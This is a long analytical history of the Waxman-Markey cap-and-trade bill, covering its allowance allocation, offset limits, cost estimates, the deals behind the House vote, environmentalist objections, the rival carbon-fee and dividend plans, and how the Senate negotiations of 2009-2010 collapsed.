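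The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities used estimates from the Congressional Budget Office's *The Estimated Costs to Households* (2009) to calculate who would benefit from the allowances. It found that businesses would receive about 51 percent of the allowance value in 2020, and that 63 percent of that share would eventually reach the richest fifth of households through profits and share ownership.

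The two figures differ mainly in how they treat the allowances given to local distributors. The budget office's 51 percent business share includes 29.7 percentage points that distributors would pass on to shops, offices and factories through their utility bills. Stavins counted all the distributors' allowances as going to consumers. Without that item, the budget office's business share falls to about 21 percent, close to his. The budget office assumed that businesses would keep these rebates rather than pass them on to customers, because companies set prices according to costs that vary with sales, and the rebates would be fixed. That is standard economics, so Stavins's figure probably understates what businesses would have kept.

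Dallas Burtraw of Resources for the Future told the Senate Finance Committee that a smaller allocation, for residential customers only, would have been enough to even out regional differences and protect poor households.

### Two billion tons of offsets

Covered companies could together use up to 2 billion tons of offsets a year, the initial limit USCAP had proposed. Half could come from projects in the United States and half from abroad, and EPA could raise the foreign share to 1.5 billion tons if domestic projects ran short.

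The bill let companies use up to 2 billion tons of offsets in 2020, twice the cut in emissions that the cap required. The covered sources had emitted about 6.1 billion tons in 2005, and the cap for 2020 was about 5.1 billion. If companies had used every offset the bill permitted, they could have emitted about 7.1 billion tons in 2020, more than in 2005. That was an upper limit rather than a forecast, since no offset program had ever supplied credits on anything like that scale. Because the offset limit stayed at 2 billion tons as the cap shrank, the share of its obligation that a company could meet with offsets would have risen from 27 percent in 2016 to 66 percent in 2050, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Climate Change*.

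*Full Committee Business Meeting on May 18* (2009), a staff memo from the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, lists the bill's many safeguards against worthless offsets. With advice from an independent board, EPA would write standard tests of whether a project would have happened anyway. Accredited outsiders would verify the emission cuts, and EPA would audit projects at random and issue credits only after the cuts had taken place. From 2018, companies that used foreign credits would have to hand in five for every four tons of emissions they offset.

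That last rule would exactly make up for worthless foreign credits if they were one in five of the total. The Stanford analysis that Joe Romm had cited against the Blueprint put the worthless share under the Kyoto Protocol at between a third and two-thirds. *How Additional Is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (Cames et al., 2016) found that 85 percent of the Kyoto projects it examined had probably either produced no real cuts or overstated them. The American rules were stricter on paper, so the Kyoto record does not show how they would have performed, but it suggests that a margin of one in five was thin.

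Strict screening would also have been expensive. EPA calculated that allowances would cost 96 percent more without international offsets. Although the bill could not provide both cheap allowances and very careful checking of offsets, its supporters tended to promise both.

### What it would have cost

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that an allowance would cost $28 in 2020 and that the cap would cost the average household a net $175 that year, measured against the economy of 2010. The gross cost was $890 per household, but most of that was the price of allowances, money that would come back to Americans as rebates, profits and public spending. The net cost consisted of payments for foreign offsets, the cost of producing domestic ones, the cost of cutting emissions, and the value of allowances spent overseas.

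Under the bill, the poorest fifth of households would gain about $40 on average, while the middle fifth would lose $235, the second-richest fifth $340 and the richest fifth $245. The richest fifth would lose less than the second-richest because so much of the relief for businesses would reach them as shareholders. As a share of income, the middle fifth would lose about four times as much as the richest.

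EPA's estimates were lower still. According to a summary by C2ES (2009), then called the Pew Center and a member of USCAP, EPA expected an allowance price of $16 in 2020 and a cost to each household of $49–$61 a year, rising to $123–$174 by 2050. Republicans, meanwhile, were telling voters that the bill would cost each household $3,100 a year.

The Congressional Budget Office's $175 estimate covered a single early year. It excluded the losses of coal miners and others who would have to find new work, as well as any benefit from slower warming. In separate testimony, the office estimated that the cap would reduce national output by 0.25 to 0.75 percent in 2020 and by 1 to 3.5 percent in 2050, when it expected the economy to be two and a half times as large.

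Since the program never began, there is no market price to check these forecasts against. *Using a Free Permit Rule to Forecast the Marginal Abatement Cost of Proposed Climate Policy* (Meng 2017) instead uses share prices to estimate what investors expected allowances to cost. Manufacturers exposed to trade qualified for free allowances if their industry's energy costs passed a threshold, so otherwise similar companies fell on either side of it. Meng compared their share prices as the bill's chances of becoming law, measured by an online betting market, rose and fell. The more investors expected allowances to cost, the more the shares of companies due to get them free should have gained relative to the others when the bill's chances improved. He estimated an expected price of $5 to $19 a ton, which suggests that investors thought the price would be near EPA's forecast or below it. The method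 relies on investors having understood a complicated rule, though they had a reason to try because they were risking their own money.

### Finding 218 votes

Low average costs did not help representatives from coal-mining or oil-refining districts. Waxman and Markey won over these members one group at a time.

| Representative | Interest at home | What the bill provided |
|---|---|---|
| Rick Boucher, Virginia | Coal | A 2020 target of 17 percent instead of 20; about 35 percent of early allowances for the power sector; about $1 billion a year for carbon capture |
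| Mike Doyle, Pennsylvania | Steel | Free allowances for manufacturers facing foreign competition |
| Gene Green, Texas | Oil refining | 2 percent of allowances for refiners |
| John Dingell, Michigan | Cars | 3 percent of allowances for clean vehicles |
| Collin Peterson, Minnesota | Farming | Agriculture Department control of farm and forest offsets; a delay of several years before EPA could count foreign land clearing against ethanol |
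| Marcy Kaptur, Ohio | Midwestern industry | A new federal power authority able to borrow up to $3.5 billion |

All six voted for the bill. Boucher's support mattered most in the energy committee, where he spoke for Democrats from coal districts. The Oil & Gas Journal's *CBO puts average cap-and-trade costs per household at $175 in 2020* (2009) reported that the committee approved the bill in May by 33 votes to 25. Four Democrats voted against it, and one Republican, Mary Bono Mack of California, voted for it.

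Collin Peterson, who chaired the House Agriculture Committee, could deliver or withhold a bloc of rural votes. He objected to EPA's control over farm offsets, and in the last week before the floor vote Waxman agreed to give that control to the Department of Agriculture. Critics of offsets had reason to worry, because farmers, who did not need allowances themselves, would now sell credits under the supervision of a department whose job was to help them.

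Stavins called this kind of deal-making "fundamentally benign." He argued that lobbying over a carbon tax tends to produce exemptions, which let emissions rise, whereas lobbying over allowances only moves money beneath a fixed cap. He was right about the refiners' 2 percent, but several other concessions changed the policy itself. Lowering the 2020 target from 20 to 17 percent allowed about 180 million more tons of emissions that year, and the weaker renewable standard and the transfer of farm offsets also did more than move money.

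The House voted on 26 June, after the sponsors had added some 300 pages of amendments overnight.

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 211 | 44 |
| Republicans | 8 | 168 |
| **Total** | **219** | **212** |

The bill would have failed if four supporters had switched sides, or if the eight Republicans who voted for it, three of them from New Jersey, had abstained. Almost any of the larger concessions could therefore have been decisive, though nobody can show that a particular member would have voted no without one.

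The same terms failed to persuade many Democrats in similar positions. Nick Rahall and Alan Mollohan of West Virginia voted no despite the help for coal, as did Pete Visclosky, from the steel country of northern Indiana, and Charlie Melancon of Louisiana, a state with many refineries. Earl Pomeroy of North Dakota and Stephanie Herseth Sandlin of South Dakota opposed it despite Peterson's deal. A few of the 44, including Dennis Kucinich of Ohio, opposed the bill because they thought it was too weak.

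## The environmentalists who opposed the bill

Several environmental groups outside USCAP agreed with Kucinich that the bill was too weak, though most had not opposed it at first. When Waxman and Markey released their draft in March 2009, Steven Biel of Greenpeace called it "a good first step in the right direction," according to Inside Climate News' *Greens Give Lukewarm Embrace to Draft Climate Bill*. Friends of the Earth also welcomed the draft with reservations. On 15 May, after weeks of bargaining with Democrats from coal and industrial states, the sponsors introduced the full bill, and Greenpeace withdrew its support within hours. Friends of the Earth also came out against the bill, and by the week of the House vote it was campaigning to block it, as The Nation's *Friends of the Earth Score Energy Bill as "Step Backward"* reported. By then Greenpeace was asking Congress to reject the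 bill.

James Hansen, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies but wrote about policy as a private citizen, objected to cap-and-trade itself. So did Laurie Williams and Allan Zabel, two EPA lawyers who also spoke only for themselves. In a video posted in November 2009, which the journalist Madeline Ostrander mentions, the two lawyers called cap-and-trade "a huge mistake." They argued that regulators could not reliably tell real offsets from false ones, and preferred a carbon fee with the money returned to the public.

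EDF and some other groups that stayed with the bill came to share part of the criticism, and later told Bartosiewicz and Miley that they regretted how much the bill gave away. They had trusted Waxman, and EDF's Steve Cochran said they might not have accepted the same deals from John Dingell, the more industry-friendly chairman whom Waxman had replaced.

### The case against passing it

The bill's 2020 target was far below what climate scientists recommended. Greenpeace's director, Phil Radford, said in Inside Climate News' *Greenpeace* that developed countries needed to cut emissions to 25 to 40 percent below 1990 levels by 2020, while the bill's domestic target came to about 4 percent. The bill used 2005 as its baseline, which made its target 17 percent and would make the scientists' range roughly 35 to 50 percent.

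Joe Romm, who by now supported the bill, answered Hansen in Grist. He conceded that the target was "inarguably too weak from a scientific perspective" and blamed the lost years under George W. Bush. A law that took effect in 2012 would have needed to cut emissions by about 40 percent in eight years to satisfy Hansen, which no Congress would require. In Discover's *Climate Bill Passes House Committee, and Some Enviros Jump Ship*, Romm put the chance of averting catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent even if the bill became law.

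Offsets weakened the target further. Greenpeace calculated that companies could use them to avoid cutting their own emissions for more than a decade. *Guest Post by Jim Hansen* (Hansen, 2009) objects that the United States would pay other countries to preserve forests while loggers simply moved elsewhere. Romm replied that only three of more than a thousand Kyoto offset projects had involved forests. He added that the bill's separate forest program would measure deforestation across whole countries, so it would still count logging that moved elsewhere in the same country. This answered Hansen's example well but not the wider worry about offsets, since nearly all the dubious Kyoto credits must have come from other kinds of project.

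The opponents also wanted to keep EPA's existing powers. Friends of the Earth's *Waxman-Markey Strips EPA of Clean Air Act Authority to Fight Global Warming* (2009) lists what the agency would lose, including the power to set technology standards for sources under the cap and to review new plants for their greenhouse gases. If the carbon market failed, EPA could not step in. (The group also claimed that the bill had no significant penalties, overlooking the fine of twice the auction price.)

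Romm agreed that the bill should preserve these powers but thought the opponents overrated them. EPA had not yet used them on power plants, and he expected rules for existing plants to take years and provoke much litigation. EPA did not issue such a rule until 2015, and the Supreme Court suspended it the next year before it took effect. In 2022 the Court ruled that EPA could not require the kind of shift away from coal that the rule relied on. In February 2026 the agency revoked its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which had been the legal basis for regulating them.

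Even if all three objections were correct, a small cut in emissions would still be better than none. To justify rejecting the bill, its opponents needed to show that passing it would prevent something better. Hansen claimed this outright, calling the bill "less than worthless" because it would delay a sound policy by at least a decade. Brent Blackwelder, the president of Friends of the Earth, said in The Nation that if Congress could not pass a stronger law, its first task was "to expand what is politically possible."

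The strength of this argument depends on the chance of passing a better law later. If a better law would cut emissions twice as much, and the weak one would rule it out, then defeating the weak law makes sense only when the better one has at least an even chance of passing afterward. Bill McKibben, a founder of the climate group 350.org, later wrote in Grist that partial reform had helped in health care but might not help with the climate, because time was running out. But warming depends on the total carbon dioxide that people emit, so a partial cut reduces the damage even when it comes late. The urgency that favors a stronger law is therefore an equally good reason not to wait for one.

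### Whether Congress would have strengthened it

Markey and Pelosi defended the draft to environmental leaders in March as the strongest bill they believed could pass that year. They also wanted Obama to arrive at the Copenhagen talks with something to show. Michael Gerrard, a climate law specialist at Columbia, said in The Nation's *House Passes "Weak" Climate Change Bill* that a weak bill was better than none and that the vote would create momentum.

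Romm went further and said he was certain that Congress would strengthen the law over the next decade, and then do so again. The Dish's *The First Climate Bill* (2009) quotes him saying that the original Clean Air Act of 1963 was also inadequate, and that Congress strengthened it many times. In Grist's *Memo to Hansen 2*, he cited the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It required a 50 percent cut in their production by 1999, which would only have slowed their accumulation in the air, but governments amended it until it worked. Romm admitted that greenhouse gases were harder to replace than those chemicals, and that conservatives of 2009 would probably oppose the Montreal treaty unanimously. That admission is hard to reconcile with his certainty that Congress would strengthen the climate law.

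Friends of the Earth doubted that later Congresses would strengthen the law. It cited fuel economy standards for cars, which Congress set in 1975 and did not raise by law until 2007 because one powerful industry resisted. Waxman-Markey would regulate nearly every major industry. The group also noted that the bill's sponsors were urging members to act at once because they might not get another chance. If so, the sponsors could hardly count on later majorities to tighten the law.

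The acid rain program also gives the opponents some support. Congress never lowered the sulfur dioxide cap after 1990. Later reductions came largely from EPA, which used other parts of the Clean Air Act, and Waxman-Markey would have removed several of EPA's comparable powers over greenhouse gases. But some carbon caps elsewhere did become stricter. Northeastern states that limit power plant emissions lowered their joint cap by 45 percent in 2014, and the European Union has tightened its own more than once. Those governments had majorities that wanted to act, while in Washington, Republicans took control of the House in 2011.

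Waxman-Markey already set much deeper cuts for 2030 and 2050, though, so it did not depend entirely on later votes. The filibuster would have made the law hard to weaken as well as to strengthen, but Republicans could still have tried to repeal it when they held Congress and the presidency in 2017 and 2025.

### A tax, or a dividend

Hansen wanted a "fee-and-dividend." The government would charge fossil fuel companies a set fee per ton of carbon dioxide at the mine, well or port, raise it every year, and divide all the money equally among the public. In an op-ed that Common Dreams (2009) republished, he estimated that a fee of $115 a ton would add $1 to a gallon of gasoline and raise about $600 billion a year, enough to pay each adult up to $3,000. People who used less carbon than average would receive more than they paid in higher prices.

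He also argued that a cap discourages personal effort. If one driver buys a smaller car, total emissions stay at the cap and somebody else can buy a bigger one. Under a fee, the smaller car reduces emissions.

The economist Paul Krugman, a New York Times columnist, disagreed with Hansen in print the same day. Krugman thought an auctioned cap and a tax were essentially equivalent, and pointed to the success of acid rain trading. According to Carbon Tax Center's *Krugman on Building a Green Economy* (2010), he accepted Hansen's point about personal effort but thought free allowances could make a law easier to pass by compensating some of those who would lose from it. He also argued that other countries could check China's total emissions more easily than whether it was really collecting a tax.

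Hansen replied in *The People vs. Cap-and-Tax* (2010) that the two policies were equivalent only in theory. He argued that the complexity of cap-and-trade let special interests write provisions that favored them, whereas a fee had a single rate that anyone could understand. He also wrote that China would never accept a cap while it was still developing, but had its own reasons to tax carbon. China later chose emissions trading with limits that depended on how much power its plants generated, which neither man had predicted.

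Romm doubted that a tax would stay simple. A carbon tax that could pass Congress, he wrote, would start as low and rise as slowly as the price under Waxman-Markey. His doubts had a precedent in 1993, when Congress tried to tax energy by its heat content and the plan broke down in squabbling over exemptions.

Hansen's argument about Wall Street was weaker. He quoted a former Commerce Department official who said the bill had no provisions against insider trading or a speculative meltdown. The bill had several, which Romm listed. No bidder could buy more than 5 percent of the allowances at any quarterly auction, federal regulators would oversee trading in allowances and derivatives, and manipulating the market would be a crime. In 2009, a year after the financial crisis, it was fair to ask whether regulators could enforce these rules.

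In December 2009 Senators Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, introduced a bill that fell between these positions. The 39-page CLEAR Act proposed cap-and-dividend, in which the government caps emissions, auctions all or nearly all of the allowances, and returns most of the revenue to citizens in equal payments. The companies that first sold coal, oil and gas would have to buy the allowances. The Carbon Tax Center reports that 75 percent of the revenue would at first go to households in monthly payments.

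| | Waxman-Markey | CLEAR Act | Hansen's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on emissions | Cap on most greenhouse gases | Cap on carbon dioxide from fossil fuels | None; a rising price |
| Price per ton | Set by trading, with a minimum at auctions | $7 to $21 in the first year | Set by law |
| Allowances or revenue | About 85 percent of allowances free at first | 75 percent of revenue to households | All revenue to households |
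| Offsets in place of allowances | Up to 2 billion tons a year | None | None |

The sponsors promised a family of four about $1,100 a year on average. Fossil fuels produced about 5.5 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year and the population was 310 million, so paying that much in the first year would have required a price near the maximum of $21 a ton. At $7 a ton, the family would have received about $370.

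The large environmental groups did not take up the CLEAR Act. Defenders of the House bill objected that the act's cap covered only carbon dioxide and that it relied on further spending programs to reach its 2020 goal. The act also set a maximum allowance price, at which the government would sell extra allowances. USCAP's environmental members had opposed a similar provision in 2007. By December the groups had spent three years on another plan. George Abar, a former legislative director for Kerry, told Bartosiewicz and Miley that there had been "very little chance to look at any other legislation or concepts."

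They also had a political reason for caution. The CLEAR Act gave no free allowances to utilities or steel mills, which Waxman had used to win over Democrats from industrial districts. Cantwell and Collins were betting that voters who received a monthly check would defend the law. At $21 a ton, a family of four that used 12 megawatt-hours of coal power a year would have paid about $250 more for electricity, far less than its dividend. The bill never came to a vote, so nobody knows whether the dividend would have persuaded senators from Ohio or West Virginia.

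### What happened to emissions

Congress has never passed a national cap, so actual emissions give a rough idea of how demanding the bill's targets were. The table's 2019 and 2020 figures come from EPA's national inventory, and its 2025 figure is a preliminary estimate by the Rhodium Group, a research firm. All three subtract the carbon that forests and soils absorb.

| Year | Actual emissions, compared with 2005 | The bill's cap, compared with 2005 |
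|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 13% lower | About 15% lower |
| 2020 | 21% lower | 17% lower |
| 2025 | About 18% lower | About 30% lower |

The country beat the 2020 target only because the pandemic reduced driving and industrial activity. But it had come within a few percentage points of it in 2019 without any such law, mainly because cheap natural gas, wind and solar power replaced coal. Romm had predicted in 2009 that plentiful gas would make the target easy to meet. Greenpeace was right that the early target required little, but this also suggests that complying would have cost less than many of the bill's other opponents feared.

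The cap would have been much stricter by 2025. If covered companies had reduced their emissions by the same 18 percent as the whole country, they would have emitted about 5 billion tons that year, about 700 million more than the cap of 4.3 billion. They could have covered the excess with about a third of the offsets the bill allowed, provided they could find enough to buy. Whether the bill was too weak therefore depends heavily on the offsets, as its critics said at the time.

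The comparison is inexact, because the cap would have covered about 85 percent of emissions, while the inventory covers all of them. It also cannot show what emissions would have been under the bill. Companies expecting a 42 percent cut by 2030 might have closed coal plants sooner, and the minimum auction price would have discouraged some emissions even in years when the cap was easy to meet. The government might also have adopted fewer of the subsidies and regulations that reduced emissions after the bill failed.

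Later events have given less support to Hansen's claim that the bill would block a better law. Congress has not passed a carbon tax or a stricter cap since the bill failed. In 2022 it passed large subsidies for clean energy instead, and in 2025 it repealed many of them. Hansen could reply that environmental groups never fully backed a simpler plan.

### Whether this opposition cost any votes

The bill lost very few House votes to environmentalist objections. The Nation reported that most of the 44 Democrats who voted no were moderates and conservatives from rural areas. Besides Kucinich, the clearest exceptions were Pete Stark of California, who had sponsored a carbon tax, and Peter DeFazio of Oregon, who distrusted a market in allowances. Lloyd Doggett of Texas had planned to vote no because the bill gave away too much, but he changed his mind during the debate. The League of Conservation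 Voters had threatened to withhold its endorsement from anyone who opposed the bill, which gave liberal members a reason to vote for it. The bill passed without the three votes, and removing its help for coal and farming to win them would have put many more at risk.

Romm complained that prominent opponents of climate science were republishing Hansen's attacks, but there is no sign that this changed any legislator's vote.

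Senators who wanted a stronger bill tried to amend it rather than abandon it. In August 2009, Ben Cardin, Frank Lautenberg, Bernie Sanders and Sheldon Whitehouse called for a tougher 2020 target, according to Hill Heat's *Senators Work to Strengthen American Clean Energy And Security Act* (2009). Boxer's Senate draft raised the target to 20 percent and kept EPA's powers. Friends of the Earth still refused to support it, but all four senators voted for the bill when her committee approved it by 11 to 1 in November. Max Baucus of Montana, a coal state, cast the only vote against it. Among the Democrats who wanted a stronger bill, Cantwell's vote was most in doubt because she objected to letting financial firms trade allowances, but the full Senate never voted on the bill.

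## How the Senate negotiations collapsed

The Senate effort lost its best-known Republican before Waxman and Markey had published their draft. By late January 2009, John McCain and Joseph Lieberman had almost finished a new cap-and-trade bill, which they planned to present in February as a centrist alternative to the one Barbara Boxer was preparing. Then J. D. Hayworth, a conservative radio host and former congressman, said he might challenge McCain in the Arizona Republican primary. McCain asked to announce a set of principles instead of a bill. Three days before the press conference, he and Lieberman argued on the Senate floor, and Lieberman told an aide that McCain "can't do it this year."

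Ryan Lizza's October 2010 New Yorker article *As the World Burns*, a detailed inside account of the Senate talks, puts much of the blame for their collapse on the White House. The New Republic's *Who Killed Cap And Trade?* praised his reporting but replied that there had probably never been enough votes to pass a bill.

### The decision not to use reconciliation

Reconciliation would have let Democrats pass a cap by simple majority, without Republican votes. According to Pooley's book, Reid told Fred Krupp of EDF and Jim Rogers of Duke Energy in March 2009 that he might try it, and they talked him out of it. Many Senate staff members told Bartosiewicz and Miley, who repeat this account, that the bill was doomed without reconciliation.

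If Pooley is right, two of USCAP's leaders argued against reconciliation, the one procedure that did not depend on Republican votes. But they were probably not decisive. Kent Conrad, the North Dakota Democrat who chaired the Budget Committee, also opposed it. On 1 April the Senate voted 67–31 for an amendment by Mike Johanns, a Nebraska Republican, that opposed using reconciliation for cap-and-trade. The vote did not bind the final budget negotiators, as The Washington Times (2009) noted. Still, 26 Democrats had voted yes, and Reid would have needed most of them to change their minds to reach 50 votes, with the vice president breaking the tie. Most prominent Democrats said they had never planned to use reconciliation, according to Talking Points Memo's *26 Democrats*.

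Senators who supported a climate bill could still oppose passing it through reconciliation. In April 2010 the Budget Committee voted 16–6 for another restriction on reconciliation. Mother Jones' *Can Reconciliation Rescue the Climate Bill?* (2010) lists seven Democrats in favor, including Patty Murray of Washington and Ron Wyden of Oregon, who had both voted to end debate on the 2008 climate bill. A determined leader might have won some of these senators back. Democrats passed a climate law through reconciliation in 2022, by 51 votes to 50, but it relied on subsidies, which fit the budget rules far more easily than a regulatory cap.

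### Boxer's bill

Boxer had no commitment from Reid like the one Waxman had from the speaker of the House. In July 2009 three cabinet secretaries and the head of EPA urged her committee to act quickly, but she postponed the bill until after the August recess because health care came first. "We don't have to rush it through," she told reporters. EDF defended the delay, saying it gave senators more time to study the House bill. The health care debate then lasted all autumn.

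Boxer's committee was also short of staff. Bartosiewicz and Miley heard that only two people were drafting the bill, while Waxman had many aides who knew the policy in detail. Joe Goffman, who had helped write the acid rain program while at EDF, left Boxer's staff in October, frustrated that he had no part in the main discussions.

The draft that Boxer released in late September kept EPA's powers, which many Republicans wanted to remove. She added help for nuclear power, but no Republican on the committee backed the bill. George Voinovich of Ohio complained to Reid that Democrats had advanced it "without a comprehensive analysis of its costs," according to Scientific American's *What will it take to force political action on climate change?* The Republicans stayed away from the committee's sessions, apart from what Stein, writing on EDF's blog, called "a couple of cameo appearances." On 5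 November Boxer held the vote without them and won 11–1.

Boxer had moved the bill forward by skipping the stage at which Waxman had traded concessions for votes. Other committees that shared jurisdiction had done little. Jeff Bingaman's energy committee had approved a bipartisan bill to promote renewable power and efficiency, but he resisted adding a cap because of the political problems it would cause, according to AAPG Explorer's *Climate Politics Looking for Compromise*.

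### The bargain with Graham

John Kerry had been meeting weekly with Boxer and senators of both parties but had not gained a Republican co-sponsor. He then found one in Lindsey Graham, who was willing to consider a cap if the bill supported nuclear power. They announced their partnership in The New York Times on 11 October 2009, and Lieberman soon joined them.

Their plan followed a "grand bargain" that a senior White House official had outlined that March. Republicans would accept a limit on carbon in return for more nuclear power, natural gas and offshore drilling. The senators also offered to restrict EPA's power to regulate greenhouse gases. In October the forecaster Nate Silver thought the offer of drilling gave the bill a real chance. Newser's *Climate Bill's Best Hope* summarizes his estimate that cap-and-trade had 52 to 55 votes without drilling, and that drilling would probably add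 the vote of Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, and make that of Mark Begich, an Alaska Democrat, more certain.

Participants gave different accounts of Reid's role. Danielle Rosengarten Vogel, a Lieberman aide who helped draft the bill, told Bartosiewicz and Miley that Reid had agreed to bring it straight to the floor. Chris Miller, Reid's energy adviser, said Reid supported the bill but environmental groups never produced the bipartisan backing he needed to argue for it. Both accounts may be accurate if Reid assumed the three senators would find the votes first.

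After months of trying to recruit Republicans directly, the senators turned to the industries that supported the party. According to Lizza's account, as summarized in The Week's *How Washington politics killed the climate bill*, they assembled a coalition that included the US Chamber of Commerce, large oil companies, the electric utilities' lobby and the gas investor T. Boone Pickens. Pickens had helped pay for the advertisements that attacked Kerry's war record during the 2004 presidential campaign. The bill Kerry and Lieberman eventually published shows what each interest stood to get.

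| Interest | What the May 2010 bill offered |
|---|---|
| Electric utilities | Free allowances for local distributors; an allowance price held between $12 and $25 a ton at first; no separate state caps |
| Oil refiners | Allowances from the government at a set price, so that they did not have to bid or trade |
| Natural gas producers | Tax incentives for trucks that run on gas |
| Nuclear companies | $54 billion in federal loan guarantees |
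| Coal producers | About $2 billion a year for carbon capture |
| Manufacturers | No cap until 2016, then free allowances |
| States with offshore drilling | 37.5 percent of the federal revenue from new drilling |

The arrangement for oil gave Graham the most trouble. The House bill would have made refiners buy allowances in the same market as power plants, where prices could swing. The oil companies preferred to pay a predictable fee for each ton of carbon in their fuel. Either method would raise the price of gasoline by roughly 18 cents a gallon at $20 a ton, but the fee was much easier to call a gas tax.

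Winning over lobbyists did not bring in Republican senators. Lizza concluded that dealing with interest groups was "far simpler than dealing with Republican senators navigating a populist conservative ..." The industry coalition may also have been weaker than he suggests. In *Anatomy of a Senate Climate Bill Death*, a response from the Center for American Progress, Weiss (2010) names the Chamber of Commerce and the American Petroleum Institute among the groups that spent heavily to defeat climate legislation. The Chamber negotiated with the senators but never endorsed their bill.

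### Concessions without votes

Scott Brown's victory in Massachusetts on 19 January 2010 left Democrats and their allies with 59 seats, so even a united caucus would have needed a Republican vote. Democrats had already needed Republican votes because their caucus was far from united, and Brown's election raised the number required by one.

Over the next ten weeks the White House gave away three things that the senators had hoped to trade. In February Obama's budget proposed tripling federal loan guarantees for nuclear plants to about $54 billion, and EPA said it would not regulate power plants and factories until 2011. On 31 March Obama announced that he would open new areas of coastal water to drilling. Lizza wrote that Graham was "apoplectic" because he had "virtually nothing left to take to his Republican colleagues."

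The senators still had something to offer, because only Congress could give states a share of the drilling revenue or make the president's drilling plan and EPA's timetable permanent, when both could otherwise change at any time. It is also unclear which votes were lost because of the concessions. Lizza shows that Graham lost bargaining power, but no Republican is on record as offering to support a cap in exchange for drilling, loan guarantees or a delay at EPA.

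Graham had warned his partners to get as far as they could "before Fox News got wind of the fact that this was a serious process." On 15 April Fox reported, based on a White House leak, that Graham wanted a higher gas tax and that the administration opposed it. Graham had negotiated the refiners' fee with Kerry and Lieberman but now had to answer for it alone to conservative voters, and he almost quit that day.

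### Graham's departure

The three senators planned to present their bill on 26 April. On 22 April Reid said he would take up immigration reform first. Graham had been working on immigration too, but no bill existed. Reid was running for re-election in Nevada, which has many Hispanic voters. On 24 April Graham announced that he was withdrawing, and said in a public letter that the sudden move to immigration was a political ploy that made serious work on energy impossible.

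Lizza adds a reason that Graham did not give in the letter. Graham wanted Reid to defend the refiners' fee, and Reid refused. If Republicans attacked the fee as a gas tax, Graham could not count on Democratic leaders to share the blame. Lieberman, an Orthodox Jew, telephoned Graham on the Sabbath, and Kerry flew back to Washington, but neither could change his mind.

The New Republic thought Lizza was too sympathetic to Graham. It argued that Graham had blundered into sponsoring the bill, discovered how angry it made conservatives, and used the Democrats' mistakes as his excuse to leave. It said a Republican from South Carolina who pushed through an emissions cap "would be sealing his political doom."

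Graham's later conduct gives this reading some support. Within days Reid said he would take up energy before immigration because the energy bill was nearer completion, but Graham stayed out. In June he said he would vote against the bill, citing its restrictions on offshore drilling and its effects on transportation, so immigration was not his only reason for staying away. Still, he had spent seven months on the bill before he left, and a firm promise from Reid on the fee might have kept him in for the announcement, though it is much more doubtful that he would have stayed until a vote.

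### The oil spill and the final bill

On 20 April, four days before Graham withdrew, an explosion killed eleven workers on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP was leasing in the Gulf of Mexico. Nobody knew how large the spill would become when Graham announced his withdrawal, so it does not explain his decision. But the spill ruined the bargain he left behind, even though some environmentalists hoped it would build support for a climate law. Kerry and Lieberman were about to publish a bill that expanded offshore drilling, and Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat, said that any bill with more drilling was dead on arrival.

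Kerry and Lieberman released the 987-page American Power Act on 12 May. Its targets for 2020 and 2050 matched those in Waxman-Markey. To reassure coastal states, they let each state block drilling within 75 miles of its shore. This made the bill less attractive to the Republicans and oil-state Democrats whom the drilling provisions were meant to win over, and no Republican endorsed it. The bill also restricted EPA and state regulation of carbon more than the House bill did, so 1Sky, a coalition of more than 600 local and national groups, opposed it.

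The sponsors then tried to save a smaller bill that capped only power plants. Miller, Reid's adviser, encouraged a few environmentalists and utility executives to negotiate privately. SEJ's *Pollution Fight Cools Climate Talks* summarizes a report that the companies wanted relief from other air pollution rules before they would discuss a cap. The environmental groups would have had to accept more pollution that harms people's lungs in exchange for a cap on one industry, and the two sides did not agree. Obama met with senators for ninety minutes on 29 June to argue for a price on carbon.

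On 22 July Reid announced that the Senate would take up only a limited bill on the oil spill and energy efficiency. "We know we don't have the votes," he said, as quoted in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Breaking the Gordian Knot on Climate Legislation*. State of the Planet (2010), a Columbia University site, noted that debating a comprehensive bill would have taken weeks that the Senate did not have. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, recalled Reid telling him that Democrats "didn't want any more conflict" after the fight over health care (Energy Bulletin, 2022). Whitehouse's recollection came twelve years later, but it does not contradict Reid's public reason, since weary colleagues and too few votes both gave Reid little cause to schedule a debate he expected to lose.

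### Counting to sixty

The trade publication Environment & Energy Daily estimated senators' positions several times, using interviews and past votes. Global Warming Is Real's *The “60 Vote Climb* (2009) reprinted the July 2009 list, The New Republic's *Tallying Up The Climate Bill Fence-Sitters* reported the October count, and CleanTechnica's *The Key Votes We Need to Pass the Climate Bill* (2010) used the May 2010 count. A Foreign Policy Association post includes a Washington Post estimate, and The New Republic's *Are There 60 Votes In The Senate For A Climate Bill?* describes Silver's statistical model.

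| Date | Estimate by | Yes or likely yes | Others who might be persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2009 | E&E | 35 | Not comparable |
| July 2009 | Washington Post | 40–45 | About 24 |
| July 2009 | Silver | 52 | 10–14 |
| October 2009 | E&E | 43 | 24 |
| May 2010 | E&E | 37 | 31 |

The estimates use different definitions, so small differences between them mean little, but all of them put the bill well short of 60 votes. The October count, taken when the sponsors were most hopeful, listed 43 likely supporters, made up of 41 Democrats and independents and the two Maine Republicans, Olympia Snowe and Susan Collins. Another 17 Democrats were undecided, and winning all of them would have given the bill exactly 60 votes. By May the sponsors needed 23 of the 31 undecided senators.

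A Senate vote on 10 June 2010 gives firmer evidence than these forecasts. Murkowski's resolution to cancel EPA's finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public failed 47–53, but every Republican and six Democrats voted for it, according to AIP's *Quotes From the Senate Floor* (2010). The six were Mary Landrieu of Louisiana and five of the ten Democrats who had refused to support the 2008 climate bill: Evan Bayh, Blanche Lincoln, Ben Nelson, Mark Pryor and Jay Rockefeller.

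This was not a vote on a cap, since a senator could consistently want Congress, rather than EPA, to limit emissions. The New Republic's *Swing Senators Still Optimistic About Cap-and-trade* reported that Landrieu sounded hopeful about a climate bill in the spring of 2009, but she had voted against ending debate on the 2008 bill. Without the six, the sponsors had at most 53 votes and needed seven Republicans. If they won back three and kept everyone else, they still needed four Republicans. Weiss likewise puts the number at four or five.

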